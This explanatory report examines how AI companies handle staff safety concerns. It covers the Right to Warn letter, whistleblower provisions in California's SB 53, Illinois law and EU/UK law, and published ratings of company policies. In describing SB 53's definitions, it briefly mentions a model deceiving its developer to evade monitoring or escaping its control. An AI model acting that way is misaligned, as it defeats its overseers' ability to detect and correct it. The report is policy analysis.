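# How Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other AI companies handle concerns raised by their staff

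## What staff asked for in 2024 and what the law now requires

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to find out what could go wrong with the models. These employees run the safety tests, see the results before anyone outside the company does, and watch how managers respond. If one of them comes to think the company is taking a serious risk, the company's own rules largely determine whom that person can tell and what happens next. Staff can face this situation at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, at Mistral in France, and at Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees publicly set out what they wanted from the companies. Legislators in California, Illinois and the European Union have since granted part of it.

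### A danger that breaks no law

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tests whether her company's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test needs two weeks, but managers stop it after five days, when nothing alarming has turned up, and the company releases the model on schedule. The engineer believes the remaining nine days of testing mattered.

An employee who reports wrongdoing or danger that she knows of through her work is whistleblowing, whether she tells someone inside the company or an outsider. The company's whistleblowing policy is its written rules on what she can report and to whom, how the company investigates, and how it protects her. An internal channel is a route for reports within the company, such as her manager, the legal department, a hotline or a board committee. Some companies use an anonymous two-way channel, which lets investigators question her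 without learning who she is. This helps in technical cases, where a first report seldom contains everything an investigator needs.

Retaliation means punishing her for the report, for example by dismissal, demotion, exclusion or legal action. Her contract probably has a confidentiality clause, which forbids her to reveal the company's non-public information. It may also have a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company even if her criticism is true and not secret. The company may well also have a safety framework, a published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

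California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. It would probably cover the engineer if she reported that her managers had falsified the accounts. But if no law requires the test, stopping it early is legal, and she has no statutory right to report it that would override her confidentiality clause. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), which the legal research institute LawAI sent to a Californian policy group on frontier AI, made the same point about actions that clearly endanger the public but may still be legal. LawAI suggested borrowing from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if no one has broken a law.

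### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of its thirteen signatories, six were anonymous, and eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only named signatory still employed at one of the companies.

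The letter sets out the signatories' shared reasons and contains no specific complaint about Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The companies also have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, they wrote. They argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account, yet broad confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower protections did little to help, they added, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were unregulated. Some signatories also feared retaliation.

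*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called on companies not to make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risk, and not to interfere with anyone's vested economic benefits in response to such criticism. These demands reflected a recent case at OpenAI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders and rates how openly companies publish their policies, reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left the company.

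The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A company's promise not to look up who filed a report would hardly count as verifiable. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise risk-related concerns with those same bodies and the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

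The last and strongest demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Where a company has no such process, they said, staff should remain free to go to the public. Under these terms, the engineer could publish what she knows about the test if she had reported it through every proper process without result, or if her employer had never set up such a process.

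A Google representative did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. OpenAI sent Bloomberg a statement agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial. It had already changed its non-disparagement policy. Hilton gave it credit for the change but said employees might still fear being "fired and sued for damages".

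### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Google, Meta and Microsoft easily exceed that revenue, but it is harder to judge from outside whether a company meets the computing threshold. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026) counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff released the same month by the testing nonprofit METR,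 also treated Google and Anthropic as regulated companies.

The law gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to injury or property loss, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The engineer with the unfinished test almost certainly qualifies. According to LawAI, the definition might cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often use them for safety testing.

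A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", close to the federal wording that LawAI had recommended, but SB 53 adds that the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also follow one of these paths:

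- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents meets the threshold, and that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however large. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold. It covers dangers to public health and safety, which AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends as the model for AI laws.

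The engineer's worry concerns biological weapons, so it is on the list. But she needs reasonable cause to believe that a specific and substantial danger exists, and an unfinished test mostly shows that nobody knows whether it does. She may do better to report a breach of the safety framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the company promised the full two weeks in its framework, then stopping after five days broke the law, and any employee in California can report a breach of law under the older general statute. Her legal position therefore depends a good deal on how precisely her employer wrote its framework, because a vague one contains little that the company could breach.

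A large developer must also give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. It must update the reporter every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. Updating an anonymous reporter requires a way to write back, which suggests a two-way channel, though SB 53 does not require that investigators be able to ask questions through it. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report.

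LawAI spotted a gap in this design. Staff need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An engineer who reports an honest hunch, and whose name then leaks, may have used the channel properly and still have no claim under the new section. SB 53 also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote a report.

If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order temporary relief during the case and award her legal fees. The risk of such a lawsuit probably deters companies more than the state's own fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000.

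### Illinois

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). As of December 2026, the law is not yet in force. Its whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo outside audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

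The whistleblower section in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's almost phrase by phrase, including the monthly updates and the quarterly sharing with directors. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the authorities that can receive a report. Enforcement is weaker because the act omits California's rules on the burden of proof, court orders and legal fees, rules out private lawsuits under the act, and sets no civil penalties for retaliation. An employee who suffers retaliation would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

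### The European Union and the United Kingdom

SB 53 covers only people whose employment contracts fall under Californian law, so it excludes staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and everyone at Mistral in Paris.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so skipping a safety evaluation can break the law. The EU Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, which now include the AI Act. According to Kodama and Chen, this protection becomes enforceable in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The Directive also protects contractors and relatives who might suffer because of a report, and it requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal reporting channel.

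Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and lists seven examples of indicators. One is informing workers of the whistleblowing policy every year and making it readily available to them, "such as by publishing it on their website". Another is not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen describe both as commitments, but the measure lists them only as examples of indicators, so a company could argue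 that it meets the measure through other signs of a healthy culture.

British law is older and in one respect broader. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, now part of the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects workers, including many agency workers, who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that their information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. One kind is danger to the health or safety of any individual, which need not involve illegality or a minimum number of deaths. But the danger must be actual or "likely", so the law may not protect a worker who warns of a catastrophic but improbable risk.

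### How much of the letter became law

The rules on contracts meet only part of the letter's demand. In California, and soon in Illinois, no agreement can stop a covered employee from taking a qualifying concern to the attorney general or a federal authority. British and EU law also override contract terms that would block a protected report. But none of these laws bans non-disparagement clauses outright, and SB 53 can leave in place a clause that stops the engineer from criticising her employer's testing in an interview.

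California law now requires large developers to have an anonymous process for raising concerns, and its reports must reach the board. Anonymity is less secure when staff report to regulators. Covered employees can use the attorney general's hotline, but LawAI found no requirement that the state keep their identity confidential. The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. No law on either side of the Atlantic creates the independent expert body that the signatories wanted or requires companies to make anonymity verifiable. Only Measure 8.3 addresses the culture of open criticism, and its other indicators include staff surveys and room to challenge decisions about risk.

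SB 53 offers no express protection for going public, even in an emergency. The British act, which had been in force for a quarter of a century when the signatories wrote their letter, comes closest to what they asked for on this point. A worker in London who has already told her employer is protected if she takes substantially the same information to a newspaper, provided she reasonably believes it is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, and can satisfy a tribunal that going to the press was reasonable. The Directive has a similar rule for cases where earlier reports brought no adequate action or the public faces imminent danger.

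None of these rules requires a company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework on its website, but it only has to give covered employees a notice of their statutory whistleblowing rights, which it can display in the workplace or send out once a year. The Illinois act has the same notice rule. The Directive requires employers to inform the people who may use the internal channel, and British law does not generally require an employer to have a policy at all. Measure 8.3, part of a voluntary code, comes closest because it suggests publication as one way of meeting one of its examples. Each company therefore decides whether an outsider, or an engineer weighing a job offer, can read its policy. AIWI has been campaigning for companies to publish theirs.

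## What each company has made public

AIWI began its campaign in July 2025 by rating six companies. It distinguished between disclosing that a whistleblowing policy exists, publishing the policy, and publishing evidence of how well it works. All six companies have disclosed that they have a policy. By mid-2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs, and none of the six had published such evidence.

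### How outsiders rate openness

In *AI Companies*, the main page of AIWI's campaign, a company reaches Level 0 by disclosing that it has a policy. A sentence saying so, a general promise not to retaliate and a hotline number are enough. AIWI calls this insufficient because outsiders learn almost nothing from it about how the company treats a report.

At Level 1 the company publishes the policy itself, or several policies if the rules differ between countries. AIWI gives examples of what the published text should contain:

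- whom the policy protects and which kinds of wrongdoing it covers, with related documents such as the safety framework also public;
- the reporting channels and the investigation procedure, including deadlines, appeals and the department in charge;
- guarantees of independence, and the protection and support a reporter can expect;
- the reporter's rights to go to the authorities or the public;
- a statement that individuals can enforce these rights, and one from senior leaders that the policy is in active use.

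AIWI asks every AI company to meet at least Level 1. The campaign's press release, posted on Whistleblower-Netzwerk's website (2025), calls publication "a minimum standard".

At Level 2, the company publishes how many reports it received and what came of them, how many reporters complained of retaliation, what share of them later left, and whether staff know and trust the system. AIWI warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good, because staff may be afraid to report concerns.

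These levels measure only openness. A company can reach Level 1 by publishing a poor policy, and can reach Level 2 even if its figures show retaliation.

In June 2026, AIWI's table listed OpenAI at Level 1 and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral at Level 0. The ratings were the same as in August 2025, but Anthropic's was out of date because the company had by then published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades nine AI companies, counts this as a public whistleblowing policy. FLI's June 2026 findings agree with AIWI's for the other four companies at Level 0.

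FLI uses its own tiers: no transparency, fragments public, and full policy public. Within the top tier, it also looks at whether outsiders can understand the policy without access to internal documents. It also looks for published figures on reports, outcomes and staff trust, much as AIWI's Level 2 requires. The middle tier is so wide that it would include both a ten-page code with most of the rules in it and a single sentence on a website.

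A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), is a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman tracks what companies do about extreme risks. Its latest scores are dated 13 July 2025. None of its seven categories covers whistleblowing. In the closest category, which covers sharing information on incidents, risks and capabilities, xAI scored 28%, Google DeepMind 13%, and Meta and Microsoft 0%. Stein-Perlman stands by the site's words more than its numbers.

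In 2024, Stein-Perlman published *questions for labs*, a list of questions sent to several companies a week earlier. They included whether the companies had a process for staff with safety concerns and whether they could promise not to use non-disparagement agreements. One person replied in a personal capacity and answered none of the questions. Stein-Perlman had not managed to reach Microsoft and admitted to not pressing the companies hard.

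### Google DeepMind

Google publishes a Code of Conduct that covers Google DeepMind. According to FLI, it sets out what kinds of concerns employees can raise and with whom, and it forbids retaliation. It applies to employees and the "extended workforce".

In *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a set of survey answers from AI companies published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Google answered that its whistleblowing policy is public and linked to the Code. It added that "several internal policies" also cover whistleblowing. FLI nevertheless recorded that Google DeepMind has no public policy and has not explained why. The second point is a little unfair, since the survey asked for reasons only from companies that said their policy was private.

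Google's reading has some merit under Level 1. The Code is a public document with reporting routes, a scope and a ban on retaliation, all of which are on AIWI's list. AIWI does not require every item on that list. It placed OpenAI at Level 1 even though OpenAI told FLI in 2025 that its policy set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Missing deadlines alone should therefore not disqualify Google.

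Google's remark about its internal policies is the bigger problem. If the detailed rules are in documents that only staff can open, the Code is just an introduction to the policy. For example, Google described its investigation timeframes to FLI, but FLI mentions none in its summary of the Code. AIWI also asks for each version of a policy that varies by jurisdiction, and Google DeepMind is based in London, where whistleblowing law differs from California's. On balance, AIWI and FLI seem right to say that Google has not published its policy. But an engineer with a job offer can learn more about reporting a concern from Google's Code than from anything xAI has published, and neither scale reflects that difference.

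AIWI also cites a study that compared whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands and ranked Google's among the bottom three. Because the study assessed the quality of the systems, it is relevant to whether outsiders should trust the unpublished rules.

### Meta

Meta's Code of Conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy but does not link to it, and FLI found no public copy. Meta told FLI that the policy is available to "covered individuals" and that the company was writing further rules for reporting AI risks.

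Meta has not published its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but it has published a fair amount of related material. The Code describes the reporting channels, how Meta investigates, and its ban on retaliation. Meta also links to an online reporting line that anyone can find, and its harassment policy is public. Outsiders can therefore learn how to file a report and roughly what happens next, but they can't check whether the unpublished policy covers a safety test that managers cut short, or whether it narrows any of the Code's general promises.

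Meta has published its harassment policy, which sets out detailed rules on how it handles complaints from staff. A general reluctance to publish internal rules therefore does not explain why it keeps this other policy private. FLI noted in 2025 that Meta had not publicly explained why.

### xAI

xAI has published one sentence on the subject. According to FLI, it states that employees have whistleblower protections that let them take concerns about "imminent threats to public safety" to the relevant government agencies.

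That promise is too narrow to cover the engineer with the unfinished test, because she could not say that anything was imminent. It also doesn't include an internal channel for her to use first or a procedure for what happens after she reports.

In the 2025 survey, xAI said that its policy was not public and gave no reason. It answered most of the detailed questions that followed, so outsiders know more about its policy from FLI's survey than from anything xAI has published. xAI did not complete the 2026 survey, so FLI reused its 2025 answers. Those answers may be out of date, because SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and SpaceX's reporting rules may now apply to xAI's staff.

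### Microsoft

Neither AIWI nor FLI rates Microsoft, but FLI lists Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are highly open about their whistleblowing systems and publish yearly statistics. Publishing such statistics is part of what AIWI asks for at Level 2, and none of the six companies in AIWI's table has done it.

Outsiders could learn little about how Microsoft handles concerns about AI from company-wide statistics on staff reports. The company sells operating systems, cloud computing and games, and a yearly total would mix complaints about expenses and harassment with any about a model's safety. Outsiders would need figures broken down by subject, and preferably some account of what the company did about the reports.

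### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral says on its website that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but FLI found no public copy of the policy. Mistral describes the channel as a way for "users" to report problems or suspected fraud, so it is unclear whether it means staff, customers or both. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice but has not followed the code's suggestion to publish the policy.

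Alibaba has a public Code of Ethics that refers to separate whistleblower rules and procedures. Under the Code, employees can report violations of the law, the Code or company policy to a compliance officer, and Alibaba promises not to retaliate. FLI links to a copy filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2014, years before Alibaba released its Qwen models, and found no full whistleblowing policy. It found nothing public from DeepSeek or from Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models. Z.ai took part in FLI's survey but skipped the questions on whistleblowing.

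### The case for publication

Like the Right to Warn letter, AIWI says that many risks are visible only to insiders. It adds that the public therefore depends on internal channels it cannot inspect. AIWI argues that if companies published their policies, regulators and journalists could compare them, legislators could see which dangers no policy covers, and job applicants could consider the policies when deciding where to work.

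Even when employees can read the policy on the company's internal network, a public copy lets them read it at home without leaving a record at work. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reports that a large share of them did not know or did not understand their company's system. One wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. At a company like that, being able to read the policy privately could matter a good deal.

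It is reasonable to conclude from the interviews that some staff do not know about the official channels or are afraid to use them, but not to estimate how many. AIWI's campaign page does not give the number of people interviewed, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

AIWI also argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy does a company almost no harm, because the policy contains procedures and legal guarantees rather than algorithms or business plans. Companies in other industries publish theirs, including the chipmaking-equipment manufacturer ASML, the steelmaker Tata Steel, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. This is good evidence that companies can publish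 their policies and case statistics without disrupting their business.

AIWI's claims about business benefits support its case less strongly. A 2020 George Washington University study examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. Active channels may catch problems early, or well-run firms may simply have both more reports and fewer fines. The study measured how much staff used the channels and did not test whether publishing a policy increases that use.

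### The case against, and its limits

The companies that keep their policies private have said little in public to defend doing so. For its late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish their policies, and neither answered. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company had responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop under threat of legal action. Koch said AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch, and declined to name it because AIWI was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter without naming the company.

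Transformer reports that executives worry that whistleblowing could make their companies unmanageable, and that staff might release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have used the trade secrets argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections. Both worries are about what staff may disclose and to whom, so they don't justify hiding the rules. A company could publish a strict policy that forbids leaks to the press without making its trade secrets less safe.

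A more relevant objection is legal. A dismissed employee can already rely on an internal policy in court, but once the policy is public, regulators and investors can hold the company to it as well. A cautious legal department might therefore make the text vague before releasing it, just as companies have a reason to write vague safety frameworks under SB 53. The public policy could then promise staff less than the private one did.

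Level 2 disclosures may reveal who filed a report. For example, if a company has a dozen people working on dangerous capabilities and discloses that it received one report about a biological weapons test, colleagues may guess who filed it. The company can avoid this by publishing only totals for its whole workforce, but those figures are of little use to anyone interested in AI.

AIWI itself accepts that a public policy can have large gaps and that managers may ignore it. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Transformer called the policy quite general, with little detail on how OpenAI would protect people who used it. It also pointed out that reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company in a dispute.

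AIWI responds that outsiders can criticize a policy in this way only if they can read it, and that the resulting pressure improves policies over time. OpenAI updated its policy in January 2026, and The Information suggested that the change could push other companies to follow. But SB 53 took effect the same month and may have influenced the update more than any critic did.

A policy also does not show how a company will behave in a dispute. OpenAI's policy had been public for almost two years when the company dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October 2026. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. They denied this and said they had dealt with outside parties only as their jobs required. Koch (2026) took the researchers' side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber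 Scorah. OpenAI's policy does not show whose account is right. Level 2 figures would not settle an individual case like this either, but they would show how often people who file reports at a company later leave it.

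## What the unpublished policies are said to contain

People who see wrongdoing at work often raise it with their employer first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme pays for tips about financial misconduct. Three-quarters of the people who received an award had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisation, according to figures cited in *Call on AI Companies*, a post from AIWI's campaign.

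Most of what outsiders know about the internal rules at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI comes from a questionnaire that FLI sends to companies for its index. Google and xAI answered it for the December 2025 edition, and Meta for the July 2026 edition. In 2026 Google replied only that nothing had changed, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not reply.

### What the companies answered

The questionnaire has sixteen questions on whistleblowing, most of them multiple choice. The companies' answers below are from the surveys that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025 and 2026.

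| | Google (2025) | Meta (2026) | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | All five kinds listed | All five kinds listed | Breaches of law only |
| People protected | All six groups listed | All six groups listed | Apparently skipped |
| Who can receive a report | Board, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR, independent third party, authorities | Apparently skipped | Manager, legal, HR, authorities |
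| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical safeguards | Apparently skipped | Yes, no safeguards specified |
| Reports to outsiders | Protected under all listed conditions | Apparently skipped | Protected if made to a competent regulator |
| Deadlines | Apparently the strongest option | Apparently skipped | None |

The five kinds of concern are breaches of law, breaches of the company's safety framework, credible safety concerns even if no specific policy was broken, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading statements about AI capabilities. The engineer whose managers stopped her test after five days could report this as a credible safety concern at Google or Meta. If they stopped it to keep the release date, it would probably also count as pressure to compromise safety standards. The six protected groups include former employees, contractors and people who help a whistleblower.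 Google says former employees and contractors have fewer channels.

At xAI, she would need at least reasonable grounds to think that stopping the test was illegal. She might have them, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, and xAI's revenue is now combined with SpaceX's when deciding whether it is a large developer. But she would have to work this out before she knew whether the policy covered her. She would also have no route to the board, which Google says it offers and which could be the most useful channel if a senior executive had stopped the test.

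Asked whether its policy protects staff who go to "external parties" when internal channels fail, Google chose full protection. The question gives regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples of such parties, and the conditions listed include an imminent risk of serious harm, a reasonable fear of retaliation and an investigation that misses its deadline. Taken literally, Google's answer comes close to the last demand of the Right to Warn letter. OpenAI chose the same option but added a note saying that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Google added no such note, so it is unclear whether its engineers could safely speak to a newspaper or only to a regulator.

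Google appears to have chosen the strongest option on deadlines. It promises an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and a final outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, the reporter may escalate the matter internally and also take it to regulators or other outsiders. These terms could matter more to the engineer than the number of listed recipients, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the model has been on sale for six months.

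Google also says its policy forbids all seven forms of retaliation on the list, from dismissal to blacklisting within the industry, and sets out penalties for managers who retaliate. Google did not tick concrete remedies for the victim, such as compensation or reinstatement. According to xAI's answers, its policy names no specific forms of retaliation, penalties or remedies.

All three companies say that their policies protect reports made in good faith, and that their investigators can open a case involving senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Google and Meta say that investigators can also consult the company's own AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. An investigator from the legal department would need that help to judge whether nine missing days of testing mattered.

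### Meta's planned protocol

In 2026, Meta was drafting a protocol for staff reports about AI risks. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that the protocol would cover breaches of the company's safety framework (the Advanced AI Scaling Framework) and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk, which is almost the wording of SB 53. Staff could report confidentially or anonymously through internal channels. All reports would eventually go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

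These recipients would understand a technical complaint and could act on it, which is an advantage over a general hotline. They are also among the people whose decisions a report is most likely to question. If the engineer worked at Meta and reported that the Chief AI Officer had ordered the test to stop, her report would reach that officer, as Meta describes the protocol. Anonymity might not help her much, because only a few people would have known about the order.

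Meta's description mentions no exception for such a case. SB 53's exception for accused officers and directors applies only to the quarterly sharing of reports. A sensible final version would apply this exception from the start and send the report to a board committee instead. In its July 2026 marks, FLI gave Meta zero for a separate channel for complaints about executives.

Meta said that its existing policy explicitly covers breaches of its safety framework, but it was still writing a protocol for reporting those breaches. Perhaps the existing policy already protects employees who report them and the protocol will only add a procedure. But if Meta answered with the protocol in mind, an employee who reported a breach before it took effect might not be protected.

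### How FLI turns the answers into a score

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using the survey answers and whatever the company has published. It gives a zero where it has no information. It derived the items from ISO 37002 (an international guideline on whistleblowing systems), International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, and added some specific to AI.

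The items fall into five groups, and the published totals match the average of the five group averages. Meta's result for July 2026 works out like this:

| Group | Items | Meta's marks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 55 of 80 | 6.9 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 40 of 70 | 5.7 |
| Investigation | 5 | 8 of 50 | 1.6 |
| Governance of the system | 5 | 10 of 50 | 2.0 |
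| AI-specific provisions | 4 | 30 of 40 | 7.5 |

The averages add up to 23.7, and a fifth of that is 4.7. The groups are weighted equally, so each of the four AI items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on channels. Meta gets 1.5 of its 4.7 points from the AI items, so the doubt about its framework answer affects its total quite a lot.

The governance group covers data retention, case records, training, outside certification and statistics on how well the system works. None of the sixteen questions is about any of these, so a company that publishes nothing and answers only what FLI asks gets zero on a fifth of the score. Google scored zero on all five items. Meta's 10 points are all for training and probably come from its published harassment policy, which FLI lists as a source.

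That source also makes some of Meta's other marks less reassuring. Meta appears to have skipped the question on forms of retaliation, but FLI gave it full marks for listing them. If FLI took the list from the harassment policy, it may not apply to someone who reports a dangerous model.

### Why the scores changed

The totals below come from the editions that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

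| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In July 2026 Anthropic scored 5.7 and OpenAI 5.4. For comparison, in July 2025 FLI gave ISO 37002 a score of 8.35, leaving out the AI items.

The score increases in the table may reflect fuller disclosure, better policies or both, and the scores cannot separate the two. Google's score tripled within five months. About half of that rise came from the AI group, where Google went from 0.5 to 9, and in its survey answers for December Google ticked every AI concern listed. Meta's jump in 2026 has a similar explanation. It had zero for AI provisions in December, when its answers were not among those FLI published, and 7.5 once it had answered.

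xAI went the other way. In July 2025 it had the highest AI mark of all seven companies, 6 out of 10, and in December it had zero. Its December survey answers would explain the fall, since they limited the policy to breaches of law.

FLI also changed its marks without any reported change in a policy. Google told FLI in 2026 that nothing was different from the year before, yet 11 of its 29 marks changed. Its marks rose from 2 to 8 for confidentiality and from 0 to 8 for protecting people who handle or support a report. Google may have published something relevant in between. But its mark for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0, as did OpenAI's and Meta's in the same edition, and xAI's fell from 5 to 0. FLI probably applied a stricter test, since it is unlikely that four companies abandoned such a channel within seven months. FLI's survey has a question about how a company protects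 an anonymous reporter's identity but none about whether investigators can write back, so these zeros may only mean that FLI had no evidence of a reply function.

In both December and July, FLI gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months. If Google did choose the strongest option on deadlines, FLI largely disregarded its answer. FLI may reasonably have wanted to see the policy's text first, but it gave Google 10 for protecting disclosures to the media, apparently based on one ambiguous tick. With full marks on both deadlines, Google's total would be about 6.6, the highest of any company.

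There are also small errors in the July 2026 totals. Google's item marks give 5.8, where FLI printed 5.6, and xAI's give 1.2, where FLI printed 1.0. FLI seems to have left some group averages from December in place. For example, Google has 10 on all four AI items, but the table still shows its December group average of 9. The difference is trivial for xAI, but Google's changes which company ranks first. Anthropic leads the printed table with 5.7, whereas Google is slightly ahead on the item marks.

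The index is still useful. The gap between Google's score of nearly 6 and xAI's of about 1 is too large for regrading to explain, and it matches what the two companies said about themselves. Differences of a few tenths, or changes from one edition to the next, deserve much less attention.

### The Dutch ranking of Google

AIWI says that a study put Google in the bottom three. That study is almost certainly *Whistleblowing Frameworks 2024* (Sen, de Groot and colleagues, 2024), by the Dutch branch of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. It covers 70 companies, including Google, and contains the 54% figure that AIWI quotes elsewhere.

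Sen and colleagues scored each company on protection, procedure and culture, with a maximum of 27 points. They sent a questionnaire to all 70 companies, and 29 filled it in. For the other 41, including Google, they looked for the answers in public documents. For Google, they list only one document, the Code of Conduct.

Companies that replied averaged 73%, compared with 53% for those that did not. The gap was widest on culture, at 61% against 37%, because outsiders can rarely find out things like whether a company shares case statistics with its own staff. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public documents "inevitably leads to a lower score". They still ranked both groups together, partly to encourage companies to take part next time.

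Google's failure to reply does not fully explain its place in the bottom three, because 40 other companies did not reply either. Many of those had published a separate whistleblowing policy or an annual report with relevant figures, and KLM had published both. So the ranking mostly reflects how little Google had published, and it is better evidence for AIWI's complaint about secrecy than for any judgement on Google's internal rules. The ranking also predates the answers Google gave FLI in 2025. The next edition, *Whistleblowing Frameworks 2026* (Schoen, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2026), does not update the ranking because it assessed Dutch public authorities instead of companies.

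### How far to trust the answers

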